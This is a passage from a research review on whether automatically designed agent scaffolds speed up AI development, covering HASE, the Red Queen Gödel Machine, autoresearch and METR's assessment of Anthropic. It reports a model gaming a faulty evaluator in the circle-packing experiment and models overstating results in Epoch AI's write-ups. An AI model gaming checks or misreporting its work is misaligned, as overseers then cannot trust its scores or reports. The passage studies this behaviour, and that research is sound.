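*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and trained weights more directly. In its system, HASE, one small model, Qwen3-8B, can either submit a solution or edit parts of its own scaffold, without a separate meta agent. For most edits, the model's reward depends on the solution that follows. In one task, it had to place 11 points in an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. The score levelled off at 0.0219 with frozen weights and reached 0.0361 with training, 65% higher. Both runs had the same kind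 of evaluator repair, so the difference probably comes from the weights, although the researchers report only one run of each.

HASE also identified diseases from descriptions of symptoms with 87.0% accuracy. Qwen3-8B with five worked examples reached only 59.4%, while Meta-Harness had reached 86.8% with GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times larger. The researchers did not test the new scaffold and the trained weights separately on this task, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

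### When the designer is the limit

A search can also stall because the model designing the scaffold can no longer produce good changes. Huang and colleagues gave nine designer models the same minimal scaffold to improve. The scaffold always ran the same frozen task model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each designer had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, and could measure its progress on 160 tasks. The final scores come from 448 other tasks. The table shows five of the nine designers.

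| Designer | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| People | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

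The designers' overall gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points, a much wider range than Lin and colleagues found among models that mostly wrote advice. Most of the improvement was in search, where the starting scaffold had no web search tool. Search accounts for about 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6 points. No designer gained more than 3.3 points in office work.

The results may exaggerate the differences between designers. Huang and colleagues selected tasks on which better scaffolds had improved performance in a trial, and the scaffolds in that trial came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. This selection may have favoured the first three, which then took the top three places. Each designer also had only one run.

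Several searches stopped improving well before they ended. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced its best version in round 3 of 15. Qwen3.6-27B peaked in round 10, then made an edit that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. It repaired most of the damage, attributed the remaining loss largely to noise, and never returned to its best version. Other designers reached higher scores with the same task model and tests, so neither can explain why these searches stalled. Better designers can be expensive, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, compared with less than $40 for GLM-5.2's and less than $1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

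### Do new models absorb the gains?

If new base models absorb many of the gains from scaffolds, as Weng suggests, the advantage of elaborate scaffolds over minimal ones should shrink as models improve.

Results on SWE-bench Verified fit this prediction. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), published scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, scored 76.8%, and the much more complex OpenHands scored 77.6%. The gap between scaffolds may have narrowed partly because faulty tasks in the benchmark leave little room to score above about 84%.

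Huang and colleagues' data show a similar decline without that problem. GLM-5.2 designed scaffolds for three task models, and the stronger the task model, the less it gained.

| Task model | Starting scaffold | GLM-5.2's scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 10.4 |

More reasoning by the same model can also substitute for a better scaffold. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering jobs. An evolved scaffold raised the pass rate from 68.8% to 82.1% when the model used little reasoning, but only from 83.0% to 85.7% when it used a lot.

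Developers may be encouraging this trend through training. DeepSeek ran one model in several scaffolds and found that its abilities carried over well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, links this to training data with many kinds of tools and prompts.

The scaffold can still matter when scores are similar. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks, so each scaffold solved six that the other did not, and together they solved 38. Repeated runs of a single scaffold would differ too, so chance probably explains some of this. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also found that procedures written specifically for ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, still helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Weng expects part of the scaffold's role to remain, writing that "the need to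 specify goals and context will not disappear" (quoted in NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement*).

How a new model comes to match a scaffold's gains matters for the argument about acceleration. Suppose a scaffold raises an agent's score from 50% to 60%, and the next model scores 60% without it. If the new model improved because of more data and computing power, the next search gets no benefit from the last one. But if the developers trained the new model on records of the scaffolded agent's successful work, the old gain has become part of the model and the next search can build on it. The benchmark scores would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on records made with the old scaffold and one on records made with the new scaffold.

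Some researchers want to use this route deliberately. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, propose optimising scaffolds for both immediate performance and the quality of the training records they produce. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) alternates between training a model and redesigning its scaffold. Training alone removes some failures, so the method adds scaffold components only for those that remain. In such a system, a scaffold that contributes less over time could mean that the model is learning.

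### When the test cannot tell agents apart

A better model won't help a search if the evaluator gives every good candidate the same score. If the current agent solves all 50 tasks in a benchmark, a more capable version will also score 50, so the search can't use the score to choose between them. This problem starts before scores reach the maximum. If one agent solves 98% of such tasks in the long run and another solves 99%, they will tie on a 50-task test about a third of the time, and the worse agent will score higher almost one time in five.

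AI judges can saturate as well. In one experiment from *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, an agent wrote scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer decided which to accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so it could no longer guide the search. Alex Iacob, the project's first author, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that the test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". An agent may still be better than its test can show, but the search cannot select for the difference.

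A faulty evaluator can do more damage than a saturated one. In another HASE experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the model to pack circles into a square, starting with an evaluator that did not check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. The model soon scored 35.5 with an invalid arrangement, whereas good valid arrangements score about 2.6. A separate checker, which the model could not edit, gave the arrangement 0. The model then added the missing checks to its evaluator, later exploited a tolerance that was too loose, and corrected that too. Its final score of 2.635983 matched AlphaEvolve's. The model wrote both repairs, but it needed the outside checker to expose the errors.

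### How the Red Queen method changes the evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from Cambridge, NVIDIA and other collaborators, lets the evaluator improve during the search. It is named after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. It works as follows:

1. An archive stores versions of a workspace. Each workspace contains agents that do the task, agents that judge the results, and a meta agent that can edit all of them, including itself. As in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the search favours versions whose descendants do well.
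2. For a period called an epoch, one frozen judge grades the work of every task agent. Meanwhile, the system tests new judges on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the judge with the highest anchor score takes over. The current judge stays if there is a tie.
4. If the judge changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, since the two judges' scores are not comparable. It grades an older agent again only when the search returns to it.
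5. In some experiments, work that the old judge accepted goes into a pool, and later judges get credit for rejecting it.

The anchor score is deliberately cautious. For a judge with S correct and F incorrect verdicts, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution over the judge's true accuracy. A judge with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 scores about 0.73, so a judge is less likely to be selected because of a short lucky run. The interval between possible changes of judge doubles each time, which limits regrading to at most twice the total number of evaluations.

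The researchers compared this method with a similar search with fixed evaluators. The table shows the best agent from each search and how many tokens were used before it was found. Output tokens count five times as much as input tokens because they cost more.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator | Who judged the final work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks solved | 75.0% (429 million) | 82.1% (587 million) | Hidden tests |
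| Papers accepted | 21.8% (42.5 million) | 40.5% (221.8 million) | Four AI reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, mean grade out of 7 | 3.73 (21.5 million) | 4.33 (88.0 million) | Three AI graders |

The difference on DeepSWE is only two tasks out of 28. The gain in paper writing is larger and appeared early, with the changing-evaluator search reaching 38.8% after 44.6 million tokens. But no human reviewed the papers, and individual AI reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best agent's work. In proof writing, one of the three graders had developed alongside the winning agent. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03, about the same as a human-designed system's 4.08.

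Changing the tasks can help too. In a robot experiment, people added a schedule of increasingly large obstacles to a walking task. All five searches with the schedule produced agents that could also teach the robot to jump, compared with three of five without it.

These searches are expensive. The full DeepSWE search used 2.9 billion tokens, and the version with fixed evaluators used 2.5 billion. In the paper-reviewing experiment, the researchers cut the cost of the search to about a thirteenth by giving most of the work to the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the resulting reviewer was nearly as accurate. Nic Lane, one of the researchers, calls this "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge account.

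### Yang's objection

Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in 2026, doubts that current models can evaluate themselves well enough to sustain a loop of self-improvement. Yang worries that the process may stop after the first round if an AI cannot tell whether what it has made is good (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Der Spiegel). Yang also points out that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve.

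The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² ran for many rounds, but people supplied their tests, so they don't address this objection. The Red Queen method goes further because its system develops some of its own judges, but each new judge has to do well on answers from outside the loop: past decisions about papers, human grades for proofs, or test results for code. The method can therefore extend human judgement to work that no person has checked, which is useful where past verdicts exist but a good automatic test does not. It doesn't show that a system can recognise good work without those outside answers.

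The pool of previously accepted work doesn't remove this dependence. It rewards later judges for rejecting that work whether or not it was good, so as the agents improve, more of those rejections will be mistakes. In paper reviewing, the pool did correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The fixed-evaluator search had produced a reviewer that accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones, while the new reviewer accepted both at similar rates. But it was only 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the biased reviewer.

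Self-evaluation can be hard even with test results as a guide. During the DeepSWE search, every new code reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The last accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also rejected 65% of the patches that passed. The best coding agent had appeared much earlier, after three changes of reviewer, when the reviewers still accepted almost everything, so their verdicts probably explain little of its two-task lead. Edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared may have helped more, and the lead could also be luck.

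## Have automatically designed scaffolds sped up the making of new AI models?

A better scaffold can speed up AI development only if the agent using it does better AI research and that research leads to better models. Evidence on both steps has grown quickly since early 2026, as agents have begun to improve training code and AI companies to measure how much their own models help them. But a study isolates the scaffold's effect only if it keeps the base model and budget the same.

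### Loops that improve training code

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a system that improves the code for training small language models. Its agent receives a training script and a measure of success. The agent edits the script, trains a model for up to five minutes, and keeps the edit for the next experiment if the measure improves.

According to Data Science Dojo, the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all of them to a larger model, which cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) gives the gain as 11%. The agent had not trained the larger model during its search, so this was also a simple test of whether the improvements would transfer.

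A saving of that size normally takes five or six weeks at the threefold yearly rate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues use, so achieving it in two days is impressive. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the improvements were mostly small adjustments, such as new optimiser settings. Some only changed the random seed, so their gains came from luck. Fortune also reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained with company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

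Neither result isolates the scaffold's effect. Karpathy designed the loop himself, and the agent improved another model's training code rather than its own scaffold. The models it trained were also far too weak to run the agent, so the gains could not improve the next search.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a more ambitious system from a company that wants to automate AI research. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It pursues many lines of research at once. Recursive reports state-of-the-art results in training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up programs for graphics chips. Amazon adds, in a press release about its $410 million agreement with Recursive, that the system beat a two-year human leaderboard record and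 a live effort by people and AI together.

These comparisons set Recursive's whole system against other people's best results. To measure the scaffold's contribution, the company would have to run the same base model in an ordinary coding agent with the same computing budget. A state-of-the-art result is also weak evidence of acceleration unless the margin is known, because it can beat the previous record by only a fraction of a percent.

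Anthropic asks each of its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The obvious explanation is that the models improved, although the scaffold may have improved too. The starting code must have been very inefficient to allow a 52-fold speedup, and a company's main training code is unlikely to have so much room for improvement.

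Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares 18 models on the similar task of speeding up the training of a small language model by improving its optimiser. The 153 runs lasted up to eight days each and used eight high-end chips at a time. The experiment was designed to compare models, not scaffolds. Prime Intellect is also not confident that methods from this kind of contest would work at larger scale or that developers would use them to train real models.

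AIDE² comes closer to isolating the effect of an automatically designed scaffold, since its gains on outside benchmarks came with the same base model. The better research work can therefore be attributed to the scaffold. But none of those benchmarks involved building a successor to the base model, so the gains don't show that the scaffold speeds up the making of new models.

### Tests of research ability

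An agent that speeds up code gets a clear score after each attempt. Researchers usually have less feedback to guide them when they choose experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models do this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts.

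The efficiency of the best models in this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, or roughly a tenfold gain by October 2026. Because the coding agent stayed the same throughout, the gain reflects better models. Research ability can therefore rise very quickly without scaffold redesign. A company whose research sped up over those months could easily attribute the speedup to its new scaffolds when it really came from its new models.

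Models have done worse at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

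In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such case studies can disagree with benchmarks because most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and agents are already making progress on those tasks.

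Neither Epoch AI nor Kirgis and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a scaffold, so their results don't rule out that a better one would have helped. It might well have prevented the overstated write-ups, for example by having a second model check every conclusion against the logs, but it's harder to see how it would have supplied the missing idea. Automatic scaffold search would also struggle to find such improvements, because it must score each candidate, and evaluating these projects took expert judgement.

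### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Benchmarks of research skill don't show that new models arrive sooner or improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this directly. 박정환 (2026) describes the method in a Korean-language summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*. Four lead authors, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on the assessment. Anthropic gave them training metrics, training compute figures, benchmark scores for its internal models, and interviews with employees. They had to request each item and had no direct access to the company's data or models.

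METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates. If a score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation uses logarithms. METR distinguishes three growth rates: the historical rate, the current rate, and the counterfactual rate, which is how fast the company would progress now if it could not use AI.

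In METR's made-up example, capability used to double every year, now grows ninefold, and would grow threefold without AI. The two accelerations are then

compared with the past: ln 9 / ln 2 ≈ 3.2

due to AI: ln 9 / ln 3 = 2

The first compares two observable rates. The second depends on a rate that nobody can observe, so METR has to estimate it by judgement.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's unreleased models. Scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence as well, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised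 them.

The confidence interval leaves out some important sources of uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger.

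Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparisons with their models misleading.

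Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. In another document published that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration in July. According to Brinsa, figures in a private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. This supports the main finding but is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same company.

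### What the AI share includes

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but they think factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, while another said AI had led people to try many more ideas, including experiments they used to skip because they took a day or two to implement.

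Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the estimate is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute, the compute for experiments, so that they can test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

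If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. After allowing for growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

Part of this disagreement is about what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic bought the additional compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of everything achieved with that compute. Tadepalli's approach is more useful for judging whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, because that question concerns what happens when compute stays fixed. Better data on how Anthropic divides its compute would help. METR's agreement with the company originally included a check of this, but 박정환 reports that Anthropic removed it from the scope partway through.

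Even if the 80% figure is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolds. METR's counterfactual is an Anthropic without any AI assistance, so the estimate combines the contributions of the base models, the scaffolds that people designed and any scaffolds found by automatic search. The figure could be the same even if human engineers had designed every scaffold.

It is also hard to tell human design from automatic design inside an AI company. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, probably including much of the code for the company's scaffolds. But if engineers decide what to change and review the result, this is AI-assisted engineering rather than a search that proposes, tests and selects changes by itself. Brinsa describes METR's account as mainly about AI helping people do research, although staff saw early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

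### Faster researchers and faster progress

Productivity figures from the same company raise a similar problem. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what such a rise would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with code, then a simple economic model gives

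researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code substitutes poorly, researchers would spend less of their time coding and more of it thinking and running experiments, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times faster for total code output to rise eightfold. If code substitutes well, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the same output.

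The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. AI-written programs may be longer than human ones that do the same job, and people build things they hardly need when code is easy to produce. With a rough correction for length and a lower speed-up for important code, Kwa gets 1.8 to 2.1 times, compared with a central estimate of about 2.5. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold rise in researcher output makes research overall only about 1.8 times as fast, because research also needs compute.

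Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from METR's doubled pace of capabilities progress to the productivity of researchers' labour. Capabilities depend on both training compute and software, so if software alone accounts for the doubling, software progress must have become two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra estimates that labour is about ten times as productive for October 2026.

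Anthropic employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The agreement adds only a little support, because Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa cites, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

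Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In light of the findings, he thinks the first effect is much stronger than he used to believe. He changed his view of the second only slightly, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. He also thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort.

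A better scaffold would enter this loop at the first step, where it could get more research labour from the same model, or the same labour for less money, as SoL-Pi's savings suggest. But scaffolds and models changed at the same time, so company-wide figures cannot separate their effects. Anthropic's graph of code output marks the releases of both new models and Claude Code, a scaffold. Kwa reports that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when Mythos Preview became available inside the company. That timing suggests the new model mattered a great deal, but a quarterly graph can't rule out an effect from scaffold improvements in the same months.

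In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that new bottlenecks, among other things, could make the estimate wrong. The extrapolation covers the whole development process, so it could be right even if automatic scaffold design contributed nothing.

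### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

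The next month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But he used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors, a much broader definition than Anthropic's.

Both statements can be true. Suppose that capabilities grew threefold a year in the past and still do, but would now grow only twofold without AI because improvements have become harder to find. The acceleration would be 1 (none) relative to the past, but ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, relative to current progress without AI. AI would then be a major factor in recent gains even though they come no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu's view may also have changed with newer evidence, and an executive's remark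 in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

Google DeepMind's results show that a large share of AI-written code does not establish that model development has accelerated. They may also differ from Anthropic's because the companies use different indices, models, scaffolds and amounts of compute. These differences mean that comparing the two companies cannot show what the scaffolds contributed.

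### How to measure the scaffold's share

None of these studies traces a measurable part of any company's acceleration to automatic scaffold design. There could still be a real contribution, because the available methods would miss a moderate effect. If an automatically designed scaffold made researchers' labour 20% more productive, software progress in Greenblatt's model would speed up by about 10% (1.2^0.55 ≈ 1.11). Cotra's figures imply that software accounts for between half and two-thirds of capability growth, so overall progress would speed up by only 5% to 7%. METR's confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show an effect that small.

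Controlled experiments could detect a smaller effect. Ho and Whitfill recommend them as the best way to improve the evidence about a software intelligence explosion, and METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a possible design. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

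The pilot measured the effect of a newer model on one task with a clear score. Researchers could use the same design to test scaffolds. They would need to give every participant the same model and the same budget for model calls and experiments, then randomly assign each participant either the best hand-made scaffold or an automatically designed one.

Varying the model and the scaffold together would be even more informative. The table gives times to reach the same research result. Only the improvement from 8.0 to 4.4 hours comes from the pilot, and the other two times are invented.

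| | Hand-made scaffold | Automatically designed scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Newer model | 4.4 hours | 4.0 hours |

Together, the new model and the new scaffold halve the time. With the older model, the scaffold gives a speed-up of 1.25 times, which is 32% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. With the newer model, it gives a speed-up of only 1.1 times, or 14% of the total. The scaffold has no single correct share of the credit, because the newer model already does some of what the scaffold used to add. The speed-up with the newer model is the more useful figure for a company deciding whether to keep redesigning scaffolds, because that is the model now in use.

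A single task would not represent all of AI research. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that contribute to it, in six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Researchers could choose test tasks from across such a list and weight the results by how much time each kind of work takes. Some tasks should require new ideas, and experts should judge those results without knowing which scaffold produced them.

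Those experiments would show whether a scaffold improves research, but not whether the research improves models. To test that, researchers could have two groups of agents develop a training method with the same base model and budget, one group using the old scaffold and the other the new one. They would then train a model with each method, at a scale neither group had used in its experiments, and compare how much compute the two models needed to reach the same capability. Each scaffold would need several independent groups, because one lucky discovery could otherwise decide the result. If the models from the new scaffold consistently needed less compute, the difference would measure its contribution to model development. To find out whether this gain leads to further gains, researchers could run the agents on the better model and repeat the experiment.
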